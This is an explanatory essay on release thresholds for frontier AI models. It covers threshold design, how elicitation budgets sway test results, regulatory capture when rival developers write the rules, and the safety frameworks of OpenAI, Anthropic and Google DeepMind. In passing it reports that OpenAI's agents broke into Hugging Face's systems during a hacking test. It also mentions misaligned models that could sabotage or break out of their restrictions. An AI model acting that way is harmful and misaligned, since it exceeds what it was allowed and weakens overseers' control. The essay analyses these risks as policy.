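# Release thresholds for frontier AI models and the conflict of interest when competing developers write them

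## What a release threshold is and the decisions it contains

A release threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model must add safeguards, delay release or withhold the model. Such thresholds mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models are general-purpose. A system that helps a chemist look for a new drug may also help someone else look for a toxin, so a regulator cannot simply approve the model for one use and forbid the rest. A threshold is an attempt to decide in advance which abilities are too dangerous to release without safeguards.

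Most existing thresholds appear in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which developers publish their own limits and what they will do on reaching them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these promises as "if-then commitments". The "if" is usually a capability threshold, meaning a release threshold defined by what the model can do, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. The "then" is a set of required safeguards, meaning the security, monitoring or access limits that must be in place once a model crosses the threshold. A developer can release a model that stays below the threshold, or one that crosses it if adequate safeguards are in place.

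### Capability, risk and compute

A release threshold can be based on training compute or estimated risk instead of capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares all three and argues that each serves a different purpose.

A compute threshold is set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a former US executive order required developers to report models above 10^26. Developers can forecast this number before training begins, and there is little room to dispute it. But compute is only a rough predictor of capability, which is itself only a rough predictor of harm. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and never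 as the basis for a release decision.

A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, taken together. For AI, it might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage. Other industries already use such thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold is in principle the best of the three kinds because it concerns the harm itself, but nobody can yet estimate the risk from a frontier model with much confidence.

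Capability thresholds sit between the two. Testers can measure what a model does far more reliably than they can predict its effects on the world, but these measurements leave out much that matters for risk, including how many people want to misuse the model and how well their targets can defend themselves.

A threshold also has to apply at a particular stage, and public release is only the last of several. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the use of AI systems inside the companies that build them, predicts that those companies will be the first to use the most advanced systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that developers can use those systems to speed up research on their successors, out of public view. A rule that takes effect only at public release does not cover this internal use. Before training, there is no model to test yet, so a rule that applies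 then has to rely on planned compute, forecasts or tests of an earlier model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that US law require risk assessments before training, before internal use and before commercial release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

### One rule, seven decisions

Consider an invented threshold for cyberattacks:

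> If a model completes a simulated attack on a company's network at least once in ten attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt, its developer must restrict it to customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The developer may not release the model until this restriction is in place. An outside institute runs the test. Nobody may change this rule without six months' notice.

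Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the token budget limits how long the model may keep working. The invented rule uses a real test, a simulated attack of 32 steps called "The Last Ones", run by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The rule's trigger follows a proposal in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which calls for one minimum standard for all companies. The paper reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, finished the attack in two of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

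A model with those scores crosses the threshold and cannot be released to the general public. Any one of the following changes would allow its release.

| Decision | In the invented rule | Changed to | What happens to the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Complete attacks | Average steps, with the line at 24 of 32 | It averages 22 and stays below the line |
| Where the line falls | One success in ten | Five successes in ten | Two successes fall short |
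| How hard the testers try | 100 million tokens | 10 million tokens | It runs out of budget and finishes no attack |
| Which safeguards follow | Checked customers only | Filters that the developer already has | It crosses the line and goes on sale anyway |
| Who judges | An outside institute | The developer's own team, with weaker tools | The team sees no complete attack |
| Who may amend the text | Nobody, without six months' notice | The developer, at any time | The developer raises the line a week before launch |
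| What happens on failure | No release | A published explanation | The developer releases the model with a report |

The choice of measure can hide a large difference between models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both averaged 22 steps, but Anterola and colleagues credit Mythos Preview with six complete attacks and GPT-5.5 with two. Deciding where to set the threshold is also hard, because a model's result can change between evaluations. AISI first reported three complete attacks in ten for Mythos Preview, and the figure of six comes from a later evaluation. The model would have fallen below a threshold of five in ten in the first evaluation and exceeded it in the later one.

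Anterola and colleagues calculate that a score of two in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. They would fix the number of attempts beforehand and trigger the safeguards once the lower end of that interval rises above zero. This happens with the first success, so the rule becomes stricter as the number of attempts increases. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in twenty has about a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and about a 92% chance in fifty.

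Elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a capability, matters at least as much. AISI found that no model it tested could finish "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, every model would have looked safe under the invented rule. In a separate paper, AISI reported gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off, and using the larger budget required no special skill. A token cap is therefore an assumption about how much money an attacker will spend. Testers have good reasons for low caps, such as making models easier to compare, but a threshold that doesn't specify the budget gives whoever runs the test much of the control over the result.

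*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's own evaluation gives a lower bound on what its model can do, because an outsider with better tools or more computing power may get more out of it. This bears on who should judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Whoever judges also has more discretion when the threshold is vaguely worded. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that companies' published cyber thresholds are full of undefined qualifiers such as "meaningful" and "significant". Many also refer to "uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, without stating the baseline, which could be a world without AI, the company's previous model or a rival's current one. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers count the systems they expect from competitors as part of the baseline,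 each can justify reckless behaviour by pointing to the recklessness it expects of the others.

Safeguards and consequences also vary widely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that for some companies crossing a threshold means "do not release" or "stop development", while others require stricter protection at each successive threshold. It also finds that companies often omit a safety margin, which would set the threshold below the point of danger to allow for weak testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.

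Whoever can amend a release threshold can undo every other decision in it. Koessler and colleagues favor setting limits in advance partly because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested a numerical cyber criterion, a more than twofold gain in an operator's productivity, but a later version dropped it. Jackson and colleagues could find no reason for the removal, though this does not prove that OpenAI had a bad one.

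"Failure" can also mean that the developer breaks the rule, rather than that a model crosses the threshold. Anterola and colleagues concede that their own standard can be checked today but not enforced, because no body has the power both to compel the necessary audits and to punish a company that misses a shared standard.

### Why somebody's judgment fixes the line

Research does not settle where a release threshold should be set. Jackson and colleagues note that no authoritative, generally accepted set of thresholds exists, and Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risk on which to base one. This is partly because frontier AI has produced few past incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare events, which are hard to estimate statistically in any field.

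The most developed way to set a capability threshold is to work backwards from harm, which Koessler and colleagues propose doing in three steps. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds risk models, which trace the paths from a capability to damage. Finally, it sets the capability threshold at the level where, without further safeguards, the risk would exceed the accepted amount. The aim is to give a reason for the threshold while keeping it something people can test in practice. The method also puts different dangers on one scale. Without it, a company might unknowingly tolerate far more expected harm from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

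Anterola and colleagues have tried this for cyberattacks, using a modelling procedure from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). For each type of attack they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* the damage from a success. They calculate this with and without the AI model, add up the differences over all types of attack, and scale the result by how widely the developer offers the model. Unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview comes out at roughly $68 billion of additional harm a year. Their benchmark is $1 billion, a figure borrowed from Californian law. To get below it, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access gives them.

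These numbers deserve little trust as forecasts, as the paper acknowledges. The inputs are largely its own illustrative guesses, and the estimate of global cybercrime losses that anchors the model has a confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The calculation leaves out the benefits of AI that helps defenders. The Californian figure refers to a single incident, whereas the paper's figure is a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds and routine malware. The conclusion about public access withstands much of this, since about $18 billion remains even when routine attacks are excluded entirely. The conclusion about access for checked customers depends on which guesses one accepts. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number. Much of the difficulty of making them lies in laboratory skill and physical materials, which existing tests of AI models barely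 measure.

Koessler and colleagues anticipated most of these problems. They add that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates, and that the uncertainty makes this easy. They therefore recommend that, for now, risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. That seems right, because even a derivation that nobody can calibrate helps expose the assumptions behind a capability threshold. A critic can attack a stated value of *P* more easily than the word "meaningful".

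Better data would not settle the first of the three steps, because it requires value judgments about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much burden to impose for the sake of safety, and whether to err towards blocking harmless models or releasing dangerous ones. Even in industries with decades of accident records, risk limits still differ widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for the transport of dangerous substances that treats a yearly probability of one in 10,000 as unacceptable. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels puts the unacceptable level at one in a billion. The activities differ, but hardly by enough to explain a factor of 100,000 on scientific grounds alone.

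### Who could write the threshold

A release threshold can have one of four kinds of author. A developer can write a threshold for itself, as most have done so far. Developers can also write one together. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that all developers would commit to not crossing. A government agency can set the limit, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for catastrophic accidents in US aviation. Or a legislature can put it into a statute and attach penalties.

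Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, since the public bears the risk. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want academia and civil society involved as well. They doubt that joint industry bodies can count as independent while the leading developers provide nearly all the funding. But the knowledge needed to set thresholds is split between developers and governments. Developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, though they also sell those models. Governments hold the intelligence about likely attackers and weak points in a country's defences. An agency or legislature would need the developers' test results to write a sensible cyber threshold, and a developer writing alone would be guessing at much of the threat.

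## What a developer can gain by writing the threshold for its rivals

A developer that writes a threshold only for itself is tempted to make it lenient. The temptations change when the threshold also binds competitors, as the common limits proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist would. Developers who write together may agree on a lax threshold that none of their models will reach, so that they can all claim to have a limit without delaying any releases. A developer with more control over the text may prefer a slanted threshold, which stops its rivals' models but lets its own through. A slanted threshold may give the public some protection, which a lax one would not, but it also moves customers to the company that wrote it.

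### A worked example

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each have a model ready for release. Tests X and Y measure different dangerous abilities, for example in biology and cyberattacks. Model A scores 60 on X and 40 on Y, and model B scores 40 on X and 60 on Y. If a model reaches the threshold, its developer must delay the release for eight weeks while it adds safeguards. Each week of delay costs that developer $50 million, of which $20 million goes to its rival because some customers switch. Each release without safeguards does $1 billion of harm to outsiders.

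| Threshold | Who waits | Developer A | Developer B | Outsiders | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on Y alone | B | +$160M | −$400M | −$1,000M | −$1,240M |
| 50 on X alone | A | −$400M | +$160M | −$1,000M | −$1,240M |
| 70 on both tests | Neither | 0 | 0 | −$2,000M | −$2,000M |
| 50 on either test | Both | −$240M | −$240M | 0 | −$480M |

When both developers wait, neither can pick up the other's customers, so each loses $30 million a week instead of $50 million.

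If A writes the threshold, it will choose 50 on Y. If B writes it, B will choose 50 on X. If they have to agree and care only about money, they will choose 70, because every other threshold would cost them at least $240 million combined. Neither would choose the threshold that stops both models, although it is by far the best of the four for everyone taken together.

The slanted threshold is still better for the public than the lax one. It prevents one of the two dangerous releases, which saves $1 billion and costs the developers $240 million. Showing that a developer gains from a threshold therefore doesn't show that the threshold is worse than having none.

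The ranking also depends on the assumed harm. If each release did less than $240 million of harm, the lax threshold would be the best of the four, and a developer who called the others excessive would be right. The table leaves out what customers lose when they wait eight weeks for a useful model. Including that loss would raise the break-even point.

### The economics of rules that hurt competitors

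Economists call A's strategy raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells cheaply to drive smaller ones out, losing money now in return for uncertain profits later. Raising a rival's costs doesn't require that sacrifice, because a rival with higher costs soon cuts its output. The firm can then raise its price or market share immediately, even if the rival stays in business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the firm behind it almost nothing.

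Their model has one dominant firm and many small competitors. If a rule leaves customers' demand unchanged, it will pay the dominant firm as long as

rise in its own average cost < *k* × rise in competitors' marginal cost

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. The fraction *k*, between 0 and 1, is the share of an increase in competitors' marginal cost that passes into the market price. It is larger when customers cannot easily do without the product. Suppose *k* is 0.6 and a rule raises competitors' marginal cost by $10. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $6 to its own average cost. A developer can therefore profit from supporting a rule that is expensive for itself.

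Salop and Scheffman add that even a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can increase an industry's profits, if newcomers cannot easily enter and prices rise by more than average costs. This qualifies the last row of the table, where waiting costs both developers money. A threshold that stopped both models might still increase A's and B's profits if it also kept a third developer out of the market.

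Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. Others named this idea regulatory capture. An industry often wants control over who may enter the market more than it wants money from the state, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. Stigler's examples include the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

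The closest parallel to a release threshold in his article is a weight limit on trucks. By the early 1930s every US state restricted the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one station and did not compete. Damage to the roads seems unlikely to explain that difference.

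Stigler also found that limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. These factors account for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways weren't the only influence, and states with worse roads may have set tighter limits out of an honest concern about damage.

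Stigler did not think an industry gets everything it wants. Politics gives small firms more influence than they have in the market. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a formal model and stressed that opposition limits how much the winners gain as well as how many winners there are. A private committee of the largest developers could escape much of this restraint, because small firms and outsiders would have no vote unless the members gave them one. This is relevant to the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

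Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained how such rules win public support. While reviewing proposed US regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them. He compared these representatives to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and gain customers when the law closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for the same law out of conviction and supply a public reason for it.

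In AI, the Baptists are the researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe. Many of them work for the developers, so one company can contain both groups, and one executive may have both motives. Sincerity is therefore a poor way to judge a proposed threshold. Proof that a chief executive really fears the technology does not show why the company's draft uses test Y.

Yandle also thought that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules, which leave less room for mistakes and are easier to enforce. He warned that such rules have "a false ring of fairness". In the worked example, a single score on a single test is the easiest rule to administer, and it is also the one that suits A.

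### How a neutral-looking threshold can favor its author

In Yandle's oldest case, the London weavers of the thirteenth century obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the realm to have the dimensions they already used.

A developer can gain in the same way from the choice of test. In AISI's simulated attack, a threshold of four successes in ten would stop Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded six times, but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded twice. A threshold based on the average number of steps would treat the two models alike. Both measures are defensible, so each company could argue for the one that suits it without saying anything false. *The “Safety” Cartel* (2026), a newsletter article, makes the general point that a company that helps set a threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. In the US cases Hydrolevel and Allied Tube,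 makers of older products used private safety codes against newer ones.

Compliance costs can also favor large developers even if the test is not slanted toward them. If a threshold requires every developer to spend $40 million a year on testing and security, a company with annual sales of $10 billion spends 0.4% of its revenue, and one with sales of $200 million spends 20%. This mechanism differs from the one in Salop and Scheffman's formula because a fixed cost does not raise the cost of producing an additional unit. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. But Salop and Scheffman recognized that a large enough rise in average cost can make some small firms leave the market and discourage others from entering.

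A developer can gain an advantage by choosing when the threshold takes effect, without making a technical argument. If developer A plans to release its model in March and developer B in May, a threshold that takes effect in April and applies only to new models stops B alone. A can present the April date as reasonable notice.

Exemptions and definitions determine who a rule covers. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts. Some of them said that companies had tried to widen the exemption for open-source models in the European Union's AI Act and to raise its compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Interviewees also described attempts to move obligations from the companies that develop general-purpose models to those that deploy them.

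A developer's knowledge of its own next model is the advantage that outsiders will find hardest to detect. Suppose A's current model scores 60 on X, but A already plans to withdraw it and has trained a successor that scores 45. If A then proposes a threshold of 50, the proposal looks like a sacrifice to competitors and officials, who can see only the 60. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this kind of gap in knowledge between industry and regulators among the conditions that make capture more likely, along with fast innovation and concentrated resources. Policymakers who know that they lack expertise ask for it, and the companies that have it also have a stake in the outcome.

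### The case for letting developers write the threshold

The same gap in knowledge is a reason to involve developers. Wei and colleagues worry about capture but still regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators technical expertise and information about what companies are doing. Another reason is that developers can act sooner than regulators, whose procedures take time and money. Stigler cites a finding that Federal Power Commission reviews, including their delays, made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state. A two-year procedure would be too slow for models that appear every few months. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that developers began to add safeguards before any law required it.

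Newman and colleagues point to food safety and pharmaceuticals, where manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products and independent institutions decide how much risk is tolerable. Developers' expertise is a reason to consult them, but not necessarily to let them choose the threshold. Speed is a better argument for letting developers draft it, at least for a first version that others can replace.

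A third argument is that a developer may need a rule that binds its rivals before it can be careful without falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams also share a level of enmity *e*, from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

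If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the teams settle at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the figure is 80%. The teams gain nothing from the danger, because all of them cut safety by the same amount and each is as likely to win as before. A rule that held two such teams to full safety would leave each with an even chance of winning and double its expected payoff.

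Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as one way out of the race. But they also find that when both teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster in the same example rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader takes more risks when its rival is close behind. Developers who negotiate a common threshold will probably learn a lot about each other's models, so a failed negotiation might leave the race more dangerous than before. Their model of the race is also very simple, with a single winner and a single measure of safety, and no team in it can write a rule that slows down only the others.

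Executives now use the race argument in public. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei hopes the leading developers can set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments. The article lists competition and the profit motive among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it is cautious alone, but the company can still choose to be cautious.

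### When the race argument holds

In the worked example, suppose that A and B each count 25 cents of every dollar of harm to outsiders as their own loss, whichever model caused it. They might do so out of conscience, or because an accident anywhere would bring a crackdown on the whole industry. Neither will wait alone, because waiting would cost it $400 million to avoid harm it values at $250 million. If a rule stops both models, each developer loses $240 million but avoids harm it values at $500 million, so both want the rule, as the race argument predicts.

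But if A can write the rule by itself, it will still choose 50 on Y. It gains $160 million from B's delay and counts $250 million of harm from its own release, a net loss of $90 million. Under the rule that stops both developers, it would lose $240 million. A would choose that even-handed rule only if it counted more than 40 cents of each dollar of harm, and at that level it would have waited without any rule. When the two developers have to agree, counting 12 cents each is enough to make the even-handed rule better for both than the lax one.

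So a developer can sincerely believe that a common rule is needed and still be the wrong one to write it. Joint drafting helps, as does anything that makes developers bear more of the harm, such as legal liability. But these remedies protect only the companies that take part in the drafting. A and B could still agree on a test that stops a third developer, C, without stopping either of them.

The gain also depends on how much the models differ. If A and B both scored 60 on both tests, neither could use the choice of test against the other, and a self-interested author would have to rely on timing, exemptions or compliance costs. A developer also has less motive to delay a rival if few customers would switch during the delay. If none would switch, A would have no reason to slow B down, although it would still want to avoid a delay itself.

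A threshold that favors the developer who wrote it is easier to expose than one that is too lax. An outsider who could apply the draft to every developer's current and unreleased models would see immediately which developers it would block. If it would block none, the threshold may be too lax or the models may be safe enough, and the outsider would need an independent estimate of the harm to know which.

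### Evidence on AI companies' influence

Existing research suggests that weak rules have been the more common worry. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in January and February 2024 feared that industry influence would lead to regulation that was too weak, or to none. In Stigler's account and much of the public debate, by contrast, incumbents seek strict rules to keep newcomers out. The channels of influence that interviewees named most often were agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews), advocacy (13) and influence over academic research (10). Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

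The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews also took place more than two years before the largest developers began to propose common limits, so they offer little evidence about slanted thresholds. The study's definition of capture is also hard to apply, because it requires industry influence to produce an outcome against the public interest, and the interviewees named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve.

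Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they analysed news articles around large international AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, with techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is good evidence of what companies attempt in public, but weaker evidence that an attempt changed a rule.

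Accusations of capture can serve commercial interests too. The forum post *reverse regulatory capture* uses its title to name the tactic of alleging capture to defeat regulation, and Wei and colleagues also question whether some corporate accusations are sincere. A developer whose release would be blocked by a threshold has as much reason to call it biased as the developer that wrote it has to call it neutral.

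Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether companies use public comments to overwhelm officials with technical material. They counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies using this tactic should have cited more sources than other commenters, but in comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Businesses were also not unusually likely to cite their own work. About 55% of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, only 10 of which were businesses.

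Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for capture through information. They did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, and they note that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Counting citations also misses the kind of information that matters most for a release threshold, such as how a developer's unreleased model scores. The developer has no published source to cite for those scores and no reason to disclose them in a public comment.

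## The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote for themselves

Developers made their first joint promises in July 2023, when seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed at the White House to test their models before release. They did not say what test result would stop a release. In May 2024 a larger group signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds for intolerable risk "with input from trusted actors", as Newman and colleagues report.

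That wording left each company to choose which dangers to cover, where to set the thresholds, how to test for them and whom to trust. Newman and colleagues welcome the resulting frameworks as a first step but consider them insufficient. They object that the companies use different categories and unclear methods, and that outsiders have no real way to make a company follow its framework.

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks, including Meta and xAI. It describes what the frameworks have in common, starting with the capability threshold, but does not score them.

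Some of the resemblance comes from borrowing. OpenAI based its criteria for choosing which risks to track partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework, and its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. But similar vocabulary doesn't make the thresholds comparable.

### The versions in force

The current texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is apparently still at version 2 (15 April 2025).

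OpenAI has announced a replacement for its 2025 framework, but no rewritten version appears to be public. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the plan on 18 August. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems in July during a test of their hacking skills. When OpenAI classified its GPT-6 Astra model on 1 September, it used the 2025 cyber threshold almost word for word. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, explains how the company contains, tests and monitors its models from training to release, but it is not a new set of thresholds.

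OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for meeting legal requirements in California and the European Union. When it published this framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

### What counts as dangerous

The table below gives the thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and AI research. In the table, "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a package of protections it already uses, including filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security measures. Google DeepMind's security levels follow a scale from the research institute RAND for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A safety case is a written argument that the developer has reduced a risk to an acceptable level.

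| Danger | Developer and level | The model crosses the threshold if it... | What the developer must or plans to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | OpenAI, High | gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | Tighten security; add safeguards against misuse before release |
| Biology | OpenAI, Critical | enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a human | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
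| Biology | Anthropic, known weapons | can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons of catastrophic potential | Keep protections at ASL-3 or better |
| Biology | Anthropic, novel weapons | can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use; advise policymakers |
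| Biology | Google DeepMind | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Security level 2+; safety case before general release |
| Cyber | OpenAI, High | removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | Tighten security; add safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
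| Cyber | OpenAI, Critical | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a human, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
| Cyber | Anthropic | (no threshold) | (nothing) |
| Cyber | Google DeepMind | gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Security level 2+; safety case before general release |
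| AI research | OpenAI, High | is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Tighten security |
| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | is a superhuman research scientist, or makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
| AI research | Anthropic | could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or helps double the pace of AI progress | Research better security; log all critical development work; test alignment; publish externally reviewed risk reports |
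| AI research | Google DeepMind, acceleration | has helped AI progress speed up "substantially" from historical rates | Security level 3; safety case before general release and high-risk internal use |
| AI research | Google DeepMind, automation | can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Security level 4; safety case as above |

The thresholds in the biology and cyber rows depend mostly on vague words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "sufficient", which Jackson and colleagues criticized in company thresholds generally. The baselines are better. OpenAI compares a novice who uses the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is the best AI models of 2023. These fixed baselines rule out the comparison with rivals' systems that worried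 Koessler and colleagues. A developer can still consider a rival's model later, when it decides whether its own safeguards are good enough.

The thresholds are set for very large harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anterola and colleagues estimated that unrestricted access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would cause $68 billion in damage a year, which would not meet OpenAI's definition. OpenAI says its other safety work also covers smaller harms, and that it set the bar high so the worst risks get enough attention. Google DeepMind uses "severe" throughout but attaches no figure to it.

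For AI research, Anthropic and OpenAI do give numbers. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the normal pace of progress, and the corresponding part of OpenAI's is five times the normal pace. A developer whose progress had sped up threefold because of AI would therefore have crossed the first but not the second. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms combined, so two years of progress in one would bring an 81-fold gain (9²). OpenAI's fivefold pace would bring a gain of about 59,000-fold (9⁵) if it lasted a whole year. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently, but the thresholds are far enough apart that OpenAI's is still higher.

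The frameworks also cover different dangers. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold, still exploratory, for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale. Its framework also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI only studies as a possible future category. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in settings where sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. OpenAI deals with the same danger mainly through its cyber thresholds, reasoning that a model able to break out of its restrictions could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

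A developer that wanted a lenient rule for everyone could combine the most permissive position on each danger from these three frameworks. The resulting rule would have no cyber threshold. Combining the strictest positions would halt the training of some models that two of the three companies could currently keep developing.

Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel biological weapons, it recommends that developers protect their models against theft even by well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security roughly at RAND's level 4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it designed for a less demanding threat. It has therefore written a stricter threshold for its rivals than the one it promises to meet alone. The company is open about this and argues that the level of risk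 depends on what all developers do.

### Who decides, and when outsiders come in

In all three companies insiders apply the thresholds, though the arrangements differ.

| Developer | Who makes the decision | When outsiders take part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership accepts or rejects the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees the decisions | OpenAI uses outside feedback "where appropriate" in assessing which capabilities are dangerous |
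| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An outsider must review a risk report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks |
| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | "Where required or appropriate" |

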